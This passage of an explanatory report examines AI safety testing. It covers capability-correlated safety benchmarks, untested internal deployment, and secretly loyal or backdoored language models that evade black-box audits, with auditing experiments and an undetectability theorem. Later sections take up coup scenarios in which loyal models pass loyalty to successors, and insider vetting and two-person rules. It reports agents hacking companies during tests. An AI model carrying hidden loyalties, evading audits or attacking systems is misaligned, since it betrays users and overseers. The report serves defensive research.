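| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
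| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, four of the "safety" benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded the same about around half the benchmarks they examined.

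The study's calibration example shows how the trick can work inside a formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. A second model that always states 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets the better score, about 0.10, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models in the study, Brier scores tracked accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone tracked it at only 20.1%.

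A company that wanted to look responsible could choose safety benchmarks that correlate strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers have cited as a safety metric a part of a bias benchmark that its creators had included only for comparison. They report that this part has a 76.8% correlation with capability. They call its use as a safety metric a mistake, and it may well be one.

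The study has limits. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be worth having, since a model that believes fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, however it got there. The correlations also depend on which models one includes. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability contributed nothing. Someone could also lower the correlation by picking models with heavy safety training. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations didn't establish a causal link and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point. The study also concerns benchmarks that researchers compete to improve on. It largely left out tests for whether a model has crossed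 a danger threshold, which matter most in the safety frameworks.

Later work makes the choice of metric look even more important. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and say whether they were unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, giving it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

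The link with capability also depended on the metric. F1 on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

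Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous while its scores improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 of 2019 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

### Models at work before release

A company can also report its test results fairly but leave the riskiest use of the model untested. The obvious current example is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The paper said that governance of this practice appeared to be absent.

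Internal use matters because a model may have more power inside the company than it will ever have outside. An internal model can have access to the company's code, start training runs and help to build its successor. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Internal use can last for months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

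Lawmakers have partly closed the gap since 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that neither law defines "extensively". A company could have hundreds of engineers using Alder-3 every day and say this was a trial. The laws also require summaries of the risk assessments, every three months by default, but not the underlying data or any independent way to verify them. A model like Mythos Preview could go from first internal use to announcement between two summaries.

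Companies disclose some things voluntarily. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes examples such as OpenAI's statement that researchers used its Codex tool to monitor and debug training runs, and Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive on average. A company might be glad to publicise these facts. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to disclose also how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring. They accept that some of this information could help competitors or attackers, and suggest giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

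At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, said that companies had run models internally without deploying internal safeguards or testing them much (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one, and that the evaluations companies published might not have reflected how they used the models.

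According to Gioino, OpenAI had already acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had said that when its models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers it applies to public versions.

Testers have a respectable reason to switch safeguards off, because they can't learn the most a model can do while something holds it back. A company that left the safeguards on could also be accused of weak testing. Neither reason explains the missing monitoring, because a developer can let a model attempt anything in a test and still watch what it does. The companies may simply have thought of testing as a way to find out about danger, rather than as a dangerous activity that needed its own protocol.

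### Who held the contrary evidence

Roughly speaking, the subject in each of these cases passed a procedure that it controlled, and the truth came out through evidence that it didn't control.

Boeing fits the part about control best, since its own employees approved much of the work. Volkswagen controlled only the car, but it knew exactly what the test would be, and its cars passed even in a regulator's laboratory. An AI developer would be in much the same position if an outside tester ran a published set of questions on its model. Outside testing is therefore not enough if the developer can predict the test and shape the model to pass it.

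The part about evidence holds for discovering that something is wrong. Instruments in the boot revealed the gap in Volkswagen's emissions, and two crashes revealed what MCAS could do. Ren and colleagues could compare scores without permission because anyone could run the models. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But this outside evidence did not establish who had known. To find that out, investigators needed the companies' own messages, minutes and simulator records, which they obtained using their legal powers. Volkswagen's destruction of documents suggests that its staff also understood that internal records could show who had known.

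Anthropic is a partial counterexample because it disclosed the three break-ins by its models itself, though it did so after the Hugging Face attack had put every developer under scrutiny. OpenAI's employees, whose emails about poor monitoring reached the press, are also a partial counterexample, because they held internal evidence that the company's leaders could not entirely control.

These cases have the same selection problem as the insider cases, because frauds that a company's own auditors stopped early may never have become public. They therefore can't establish that internal checks usually fail, but they do suggest what to worry about when outside evidence is scarce. The university team could test a Passat because Volkswagen had to sell it to the public. Outsiders can't similarly test a model that is still in internal use unless the developer agrees or a law compels it.

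## Can testing reveal a model that its own developers have tampered with?

Even if a developer gives its model to outside testers, they may not detect that someone at the company has tampered with it. Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model can behave well under test and badly elsewhere, and the bad behaviour may be confined to a few chosen situations. Nobody can yet read a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) the way a programmer reads software, so testers mostly have to see the bad behaviour to detect the tampering.

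Random testing is a poor way to reveal tampering. If Alder-3 misbehaves on one request in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the misbehavior even once. The tester needs to know which kinds of requests to try or have something to examine besides the model's answers.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. In the simplest kind, the attacker fixes both the condition and the behaviour in advance. For example, a particular phrase might always produce a particular fault. A model with a secret loyalty serves a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal.

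*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the main difference is who chooses the harmful act. The attacker chooses it in advance when planting an ordinary backdoor, whereas a model with a full secret loyalty has the goal of serving its principal and works out in each situation what would help and whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. If Alder-3 were loyal to its maker's chief executive, it might slightly soften a journalist's summary of a report criticizing him, then behave normally for the next thousand conversations. Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had put it there on purpose, which xAI denied.

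Loyalties range from always active to active only in rare circumstances. They also vary in how much choice they leave the model, from complete freedom to a single prescribed action. A narrow loyalty, which is rarely active and prescribes one action, is close to a backdoor.

Some methods for detecting backdoors are less useful for detecting hidden loyalties. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for an unusually small change to the input that is enough to switch the model's answer. A loyalty that depends on the model's own judgement may have no such trigger. However, a loyal model must in some form represent who its principal is and what that person wants, and researchers could look for that representation inside the model. There are also far fewer plausible principals than possible trigger phrases. The essay suggests that a loyalty probably takes more training data to instil than a simple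 backdoor, which would leave more evidence for anyone who can inspect the data.

### Could insiders use a loyal model to seize power?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known argument that developers could tamper with their own models. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems do those jobs and obey one person, that obstacle disappears. A head of state might get such systems by openly demanding them, but the head of an AI company would need to keep the systems' loyalty secret, because no army would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed a supplier's chief executive.

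In their scenario, an executive has already replaced most of the company's researchers with AI. He directs the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the armed forces deploy systems that these models designed. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said a plotter might need to control only about 10% of a military's systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He was drawing on the theory that a coup succeeds by convincing everyone that it has already succeeded.

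For this to work, AI must be able to replace most of the people who could refuse, somebody must instil a broad loyalty that works as intended, the loyalty must survive every test, and the right institutions must then deploy the model. Each step is uncertain, and Davidson gave several good reasons for doubt. The company may keep old weights, so a test invented five years later could expose the plot. It also keeps records of its training data, and its employees may run tests that the plotter doesn't expect. Davidson thought today's models were too erratic for anyone to get away with a loyalty that is very hard to detect. Armies would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and their contractors would review the designs with foreign spies already in mind. For these reasons, he considered the technical hurdle much higher for a company than for a head of state, who can centralise power openly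 while claiming legal authority.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a model that can hide one agenda from auditors might also be hiding another from the plotter, and that even a 5% chance of this could deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company might have much better tests than outside auditors do, and that an executive who had decided to release the model would already have accepted most of the risk. However, he conceded that a plotter would want to spread the model faster and further than an ordinary company would, and that someone worried about losing control of it would hesitate to do so. A reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* added that the plotter couldn't easily use people to keep the AI in check, since most people would oppose the plan.

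These doubts make a careful plotter less likely to try, but they apply less to someone reckless or desperate, or to smaller abuses. An executive who wanted his model to favour his investments, or an agent who wanted it to slant advice about one country, would not need to control an army or trust the model with his life. Such cases seem considerably more likely than a coup, and an auditor would have to look for much the same thing.

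### What the undetectability theorem proves

Detecting such tampering might be impossible in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain models and observers, under some standard cryptographic assumptions.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a firm to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the firm may have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm could then sell approvals.

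An honest training algorithm produces a classifier *h* that labels every input +1 or −1, while a dishonest one produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. For any input *x*, the holder of the key can find a nearby input *x′* that gets the opposite label, so that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell an honest classifier from a tampered one meaningfully better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

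Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on what the observer can see. An observer with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that this observer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also relies on.

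The theorem is even stronger for an observer with white-box access, who can also inspect the weights. The backdoor stays hidden even if this observer has the training data and the random numbers used in training. But the proof covers only two fairly simple kinds of classifier, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers and that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, about lattices in one case and hidden patterns in random graphs in the other.

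The white-box proofs do not cover today's language models, which have many layers, write text instead of choosing between two labels, and are trained in several stages. The more general black-box proof leaves open whether someone who can see the weights would find the backdoor. The theorem also concerns a backdoor that only a key-holder can set off. A broad loyalty that needs no key has to affect the model's ordinary behaviour to be useful, so testers have at least a chance of finding it. However, a real tamperer only has to escape the particular auditors who examine the model, with the tools and time they have, and does not need a mathematical guarantee to do that.

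A more encouraging result concerns poisoning, or tampering with a model through its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on those examples. If the labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with the same number of them can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor's success and the defender's reconstruction of it improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was computationally hard.

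The defender in this argument needs a good sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Investigators might have one after an incident, but an auditor with no specific suspicion won't. As Kaneko points out, reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that one exists. The argument also fails if the attacker can influence the model in any way besides adding examples to a dataset, which is why it doesn't contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. An outsider may have no other way to influence the model, but a developer's senior engineers control the whole process, so the argument is least reassuring when the people in charge are dishonest.

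Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. One is to add random noise to each input, which can spoil the tiny alteration that the key-holder makes. However, the defender needs a good estimate of the alteration's size, and a trainer who anticipates the noise can allow for it. Another is to train the model a little more after delivery, but some of the backdoors survive this. A third is to verify that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that it did not choose. They note that this suits a customer who is buying only computing power, but works much less well when the trainer also supplies the expertise. An AI developer usually supplies both the computing power and the expertise.

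### What auditors have found in practice

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind auditing game. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in AI training would reward, including things that exploited the graders' mistakes. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

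The winning teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour from the model, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that directly questioning the model had a success rate of zero under realistic conditions.

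The game suggests that deep access helps, but it involved only one model, and the one team without such access may just have been unlucky. The three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The hidden objective also wasn't loyalty to anyone, and the organisers gave the teams the real data because they wanted a fair contest.

Lamerton and Roger gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, an actual but narrow loyalty to a particular politician. The altered models were meant to encourage people with extreme views to commit harmful acts that favoured the politician, and otherwise to act as ordinary helpful assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right circumstances, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

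They then audited the models with black-box methods, varying how much information the auditor had. The five kinds of scripted test ranged from asking direct questions to writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

| What the auditor knew | Scripted tests that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
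| The circumstances that set this loyalty off, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on the model and test |

The second of these auditors is in roughly the position of a real auditor who has read about secret loyalties but has no informant. Direct questions worked best once the auditor knew the politician's name, revealing the loyalty in 10% of attempts on both the smallest and largest models and 17% on the middle one.

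Each percentage comes from only 30 answers to ten prompts. Zero successes in 30 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. But there were no successes in 1,350 answers across the three models and three lowest levels of knowledge, so these prompts clearly weren't working, though cleverer ones might.

The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that holds its own conversations with the model being tested. Its scores barely distinguished the loyal models from untouched ones unless it had full information. When it had information about both the politician and the circumstances, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40–50% of its audits. However, the smallest untouched model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, more often than its altered counterpart, so an auditor who tested only that model might have accused an innocent developer.

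A control can reduce this risk. Lamerton and Roger repeated the scripted tests with the names of four other politicians, with the auditor otherwise fully informed. The middle-sized model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for its real principal and 4–8% for the others. Such a difference is better evidence of loyalty to one person than any single alarming answer.

The loyalty in these models did not activate reliably outside the kind of conversation in the training data, though Lamerton and Roger thought that an attacker with more resources could do better. A loyalty that worked in more situations would be more dangerous, but it would also give auditors more chances to see it.

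### Looking at the training data instead

The same researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to look for the poisoned examples. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Haiku rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
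|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are too small to support Lamerton and Roger's conclusion that monitoring the data is a reliable first line of defence. A sample of 100 from the first mixture would contain about 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave fewer than half of them its top rating. It also flagged two innocent conversations each time. If the rates for the last mixture held in a set of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would give about 3,000 top ratings, and 2,000 of them would be false alarms.

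Even so, monitoring the data looks much more promising than questioning the model, which can give thousands of normal answers that reveal little. The monitor did not have to guess what would trigger the loyalty, because the data contained examples of it. One example can be enough to start an investigation, and an investigator who read a few dozen of the flagged conversations would probably notice that the same politician kept coming up.

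The main technical worry is that data used to tamper with a model can look harmless, so finding nothing suspicious in the data doesn't prove that the model is sound. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a 2026 study called *Phantom Transfer*, in which a model acquired a fondness for the United Kingdom from data that had no overt references to the country. A monitor that had full information about the attack still failed to prevent it. It is not known whether such data could also give a model a strategic plan to advance a country's interests, which is a much more complicated disposition than fondness.

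White-box methods may fill some of this gap. Lamerton and Roger did not try them, but they cite earlier work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected deliberately built "sleeper agent" models. It is unclear whether the probes would work on a model trained to defeat them. Probes might also have an advantage in detecting broad loyalties, because a model that considers helping its principal but decides to wait might carry internal traces of that decision even when its answer shows nothing.

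| Access | What the auditor can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | The auditor has to hit on the right situation |
| White-box | Also its weights and internal activity | Methods of interpretation are immature |
| Training data | The examples that shaped the model | Harmful examples may look innocent, and records may be incomplete |

Each kind of access makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. Testers can use the training data to identify a person whose interests the model might serve, black-box tests to check whether the model treats that person differently from comparable people, and white-box methods to look for the cause.

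### The case that the threat is manageable

A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argues that researchers should prioritize the problem. It considers the threat serious because people can already train openly available models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits. Public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but not with a secret one. The paper considers the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives investigators a starting point that they lack with misalignment, in which a model acquires aims that nobody intended.

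*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong essay, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Counting every technical insider with access to training would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals. An auditor could test the model for loyalty to each one in turn.

This search is finite but could be long. Suppose an auditor considers 100 sets of circumstances for each principal and runs 20 automated audits (the number Lamerton and Roger used) on every combination. Testing the 25 leading candidates would require 50,000 audits, and testing 2,000 insiders would require 4 million. The auditor would also need comparisons with untouched models, which the developer might have to provide. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search prohibitively expensive and suggest narrowing the candidates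 first.

The essay gives other reasons for optimism. Exposing a loyalty may identify the person behind it, whom the company can dismiss and the authorities can prosecute. A plotter is also unlikely to have corrupted several companies at once, so a government could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same task and look for discrepancies. This would help less if one company got far ahead, because no rival's model could then check the leading model's work properly. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not get that far ahead, and companies probably lack the necessary logging and security.

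The case is plausible, but the literature does not represent a broad independent consensus. In May 2026 Joe Kwon and nine co-authors posted a research agenda on secret loyalties. The co-authors included Lamerton and Roger, who ran the experiments, and Davidson, who helped write the coups report. Such overlap is normal in a young field and doesn't make the results wrong, but it means that one circle of researchers has defined the threat, built the test models and proposed the remedies.

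### If the insider also controls the evidence

People who are optimistic that testing can reveal tampering usually assume that someone honest holds the records and runs the tests. That assumption is reasonable if the tamperer is a single engineer who controls neither.

Trusting the tests becomes less reasonable if the developers collude with the testers. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson said that an ideal conspiracy would include both the people who shape the model's behaviour and those who are supposed to detect tampering. The first group might manage alone if it had access to the second group's tests, so he recommended keeping the two groups separate. Separation protects the company from its engineers, but not from a chief executive who can order either team to share its work.

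An executive in that position could also decide what outside auditors receive. If the company leaves the incriminating examples out of the data it hands over, the auditors may honestly report that the data is clean, and the public would be worse off than if nobody had looked. Inspecting the weights is useful only if they belong to the model the company runs. Better detection tools do not rule out substitution. For that, the auditors would need evidence that the data they received produced the weights they received, and that the company is using those weights.

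Black-box testing depends less on the company's records, because outsiders can query a released model without the company's cooperation. But it also has the weakest detection results, and the methods that work best require materials that a dishonest leadership would control.

Instructions to internal AI systems may be evidence that the leadership finds harder to avoid creating. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a plotter would probably need AI systems to do the difficult technical research, and would have to tell them in fairly plain language what he wanted. Defenders could therefore monitor the instructions that people give these systems. Anthropic's promised logs of critical development work could be used for this, provided that the plotter controls neither the people who read the logs nor the AI model that analyses them.

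### When a tampered model helps to build the next one

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop new ones, so a secretly loyal model might pass its loyalty on to later models. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, the worst cases begin once AI does nearly all AI research, when a secretly loyal model could interfere with the development of later models.

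Suppose Alder-3 is secretly loyal to an executive, and the company uses it to select training data for Alder-4, write some of the code, grade the answers and look for signs of tampering. Alder-3 could then pass on its loyalty without the executive's further involvement. An honest safety team might run every prescribed test on Alder-4 but rely on Alder-3 to interpret the results, much as a programmer might trust a doctored compiler to build a clean copy of itself. The experiments by Lamerton and Roger tested single models, so they provide no evidence on how well a loyalty would survive this process. It might weaken or change as the new model learned from other sources.

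A secretly loyal model could favour its principal in many small ways, but it can influence its successor only through the data, code, weights or instructions that shape training, which gives defenders some advantage. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* recommends strict access controls and monitoring at those points, but warns that the monitors may themselves be compromised.

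A company could use another developer's model as a monitor, but that model would need access to valuable secrets. It could also use an older model from before the suspected tampering, but that model might not be capable enough to interpret what its more capable successor was doing. People could check a sample of the work themselves, though the share they could check would shrink as the volume grew.

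The company could also keep the weights and training records of every generation. If a better test became available after the release of Alder-4, investigators could apply it to Alder-3 and work out where the problem had started. Davidson thought this possibility might deter a plotter, who could never be sure what a future test would reveal. It would only deter a plotter who couldn't have the stored copies deleted.

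## How far do vetting and shared authority protect against a dishonest insider?

Tampering with a model requires access to its code, data, weights or instructions, and an AI company can decide who gets that access. Personnel security is the set of measures an organisation uses to make sure that the people it trusts are and remain trustworthy. Some of these measures are meant to identify dishonest people. Others limit what anyone can do alone, on the assumption that a few dishonest people will get through.

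Armies, banks and nuclear plants have relied on vetting and shared authority for decades, but with less evidence than one might expect. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, call personnel security immature compared with cyber security and say that many of its customs have little empirical support.

### Screening

An ordinary commercial background check typically covers only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A government security clearance also covers money troubles, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Investigators want to know whether the applicant is honest and whether somebody could bribe or blackmail them. Private employers lack some of the legal powers needed for such an investigation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft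 from a cross-industry task force, proposes a private version of the US government's disclosure form, with verified interviews for the most sensitive posts. It concedes that private vetting is "inherently limited".

Even a very good test has trouble detecting rare dishonesty. Suppose three of a company's 3,000 staff are dishonest, and its test catches 90% of dishonest people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. These figures are illustrative, and 90% is generous. The CIA officer and Russian spy Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests, as Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of failures at nuclear and other secure sites. The company's test would flag, on average, 2.7 dishonest people and about 150 honest ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the people it flagged would be dishonest, and there would still be a 27% chance that at least one of the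 three had passed.

A second test of the same quality, given only to the flagged group, would reduce the false alarms to seven or eight. But that figure holds only if the two tests fail independently, and a person who lies well to one interviewer will probably lie well to the next. The company would do better to reduce the number of people who need deep vetting. If only 100 people could alter the weights of Alder-3, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, the test would wrongly flag about five of them, and the company could investigate each case carefully.

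*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, recommends screening recruits for personality traits such as deceitfulness and coldness, but acknowledges that this is impractical because applicants can hide them.

### Continuing assessment

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became harmful after joining their organisations. This may be partly because deliberate infiltrators are better at avoiding detection, but it is still a good reason to keep checking staff after hiring them. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening staff every 18 months in ordinary posts and every 13 months in the most sensitive ones, with monitoring in between.

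Insiders often give some warning. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague by their behavior, and 92% of the attacks followed a dismissal, dispute, demotion or similar event. But the study started from known saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also quarrel with their managers. Plenty do, and a company that investigated every quarrel would have the same false-alarm problem as before.

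Colleagues also ignore much clearer warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombing to his peers and supervisors before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have taken a long, cumbersome procedure, the army was short of people with his specialty, and he was about to transfer to another base, where his supervisors would no longer be responsible for him. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Two counterterrorism offices each thought the other was watching his emails. A manager on an AI project who depends on one brilliant but worrying engineer has some of the same reasons to do nothing.

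Bunn and Sagan also recommend a cheaper measure, giving employees fewer reasons for resentment. Acting on complaints, recognizing good work and stopping managers from bullying staff would be worth doing anyway. These steps might help with someone angry about the allocation of computing power, but they would do little about an ideologue or a paid spy.

### Limiting what one person can do

Limited access is meant to let people reach only what their current job requires, but access tends to accumulate because people keep old permissions when they change jobs. The engineer who wiped his company's game data used an account that should already have stopped working.

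Logs of who did what can deter people and help investigators afterwards, though they can't block an action. They are reliable only if the people under suspicion can't read or edit them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out or approve the same action. Separation of duties divides a task into steps and gives them to different people so that, for example, the person who writes a change to the training code can't also start the training run. An AI company could apply both rules to the parts of its work that a dishonest designer would want to alter.

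| Target | How the company could divide authority | How tampering might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A second engineer reviews each change, and another team starts the run | The change looks like an ordinary bug fix |
| Training data | One team selects the data, and another inspects it and records the final version | The harmful examples look innocent |
| Evaluation results | A tester outside the launch team reruns the test on the same model | Both testers follow the same weak instructions |
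| A deployed model's instructions | Two people approve each change, and a log stores the text in use | The second person defers to the first |

A model's instructions are the easiest part to protect, because they are short and in plain language. An attentive second reader would have noticed the lines that unnamed xAI employees reportedly added to Grok's prompt. Training data is the hardest to protect, because nobody can read all of it.

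A second signature on an evaluation result protects against a dishonest tester only if the second signer can repeat the test. If a tester at Alder-3's company reports a result of 15%, and her colleague checks only that the report contains that figure, his signature adds no protection. With the raw answers, the number of tries and enough computing time to rerun the test, he can discover that ten tries per question would have given about 80%.

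Thiergart and colleagues propose strict controls of this kind for models that need the highest protection. Code that can touch the weights must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs, nobody may program interactively inside the protected area, and operations on the weights require two authorised people. Less trusted experiments run elsewhere. These controls would make secret tampering with the weights considerably harder, but they would also slow research.

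Limited access can also conceal misconduct. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call compartmentalisation, or dividing information among separate groups, the central principle for protecting technical know-how. This helps against theft, but an engineer who sees only one fragment of a project is less likely to notice that the whole is dishonest. Separate groups at the FAA, for example, each saw only part of Boeing's MCAS. A company that restricts access for good reasons should still let a few independent people see everything.

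### When two approvers are better than one

How much safety a second approver adds depends on whether the two people's dishonesty is related. Let *p* be the probability that any given approver is dishonest, and let *r* be the correlation between them. At *r* = 0, learning that one is dishonest says nothing about the other. At *r* = 1, they are always both honest or both dishonest. The probability that both are dishonest is

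*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability if they are independent, and the second is the extra probability that comes from the connection between them. With an illustrative *p* of 2%:

| Correlation *r* | Probability that both are dishonest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.43% |
| 1 | 2% |

A correlation of 0.2 makes joint dishonesty about eleven times as likely as it would be with no correlation. If the first approver is dishonest, the probability that the second is too rises from 2% to nearly 22%. Nobody has measured *p* or *r* for AI companies, so the table can show only how sensitive the rule is to its assumptions.

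Shared ideology raises *r* because two people who both think a safety test is foolish may separately decide to cheat on it. Friends may do each other favours they would refuse a stranger. A shared boss can put both people under the same pressure, offer them the same bonus, or tell them to sign.

An outsider can also create the connection deliberately. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves took the families of two bank officials hostage, and the officials helped them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one official of being part of the plot, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule could fail without either man being dishonest, and no background check would have predicted that failure.

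Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database, but none of the nuclear security experts in a survey they cite rated a plot by several insiders as highly credible. The 10% doesn't give a value for *r*, because many of the other criminals may have been able to act alone and had no reason to recruit anybody. Under a strict two-person rule, some of them would have looked for a partner and others would have given up.

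Requiring a colleague's approval also protects less when a dishonest engineer can choose whom to ask. If he can ask any of 20 colleagues, each with an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them is. He still has to work out which one, and asking the wrong person could expose him, but he may know his colleagues well. The company can remove this choice by assigning approvers at random from another team. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose text Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion.

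Honest reviewers who barely look at changes are probably a bigger everyday problem than collusion. If honest reviewers approve half of all bad changes, a dishonest engineer succeeds about half the time even at *r* = 0. Reducing collusion would hardly help until the company gave reviewers enough time and made it acceptable for them to say no.

### What the Byzantine generals result guarantees

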